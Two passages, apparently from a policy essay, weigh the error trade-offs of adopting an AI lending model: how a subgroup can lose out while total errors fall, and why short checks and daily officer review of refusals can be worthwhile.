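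Total errors can also fall while errors for one group rise. Suppose that for a tenth of applicants, perhaps people with irregular incomes, the model raises the error rate from 4% to 8%. Their errors rise from 4,000 to 8,000 a year. If errors for everyone else fall from 36,000 to 27,000, the overall total is still 35,000. Someone in the smaller group would have good reason to object to the current model, even though it prevents 5,000 errors a year overall. Similarly, under the British draft principles, self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

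A short delay is much easier to justify than a long one. Three months of extra checks before adoption would result in 1,250 more errors, but if the checks led to a correction that lowered the assisted error rate from 3.5% to 3.45%, they would prevent 1,375 errors over the rest of the three years. Some checks need no delay. The lenders could start using the model and have experienced officers review its refusals each day, much as Utah's physicians review prescriptions that patients have already received.
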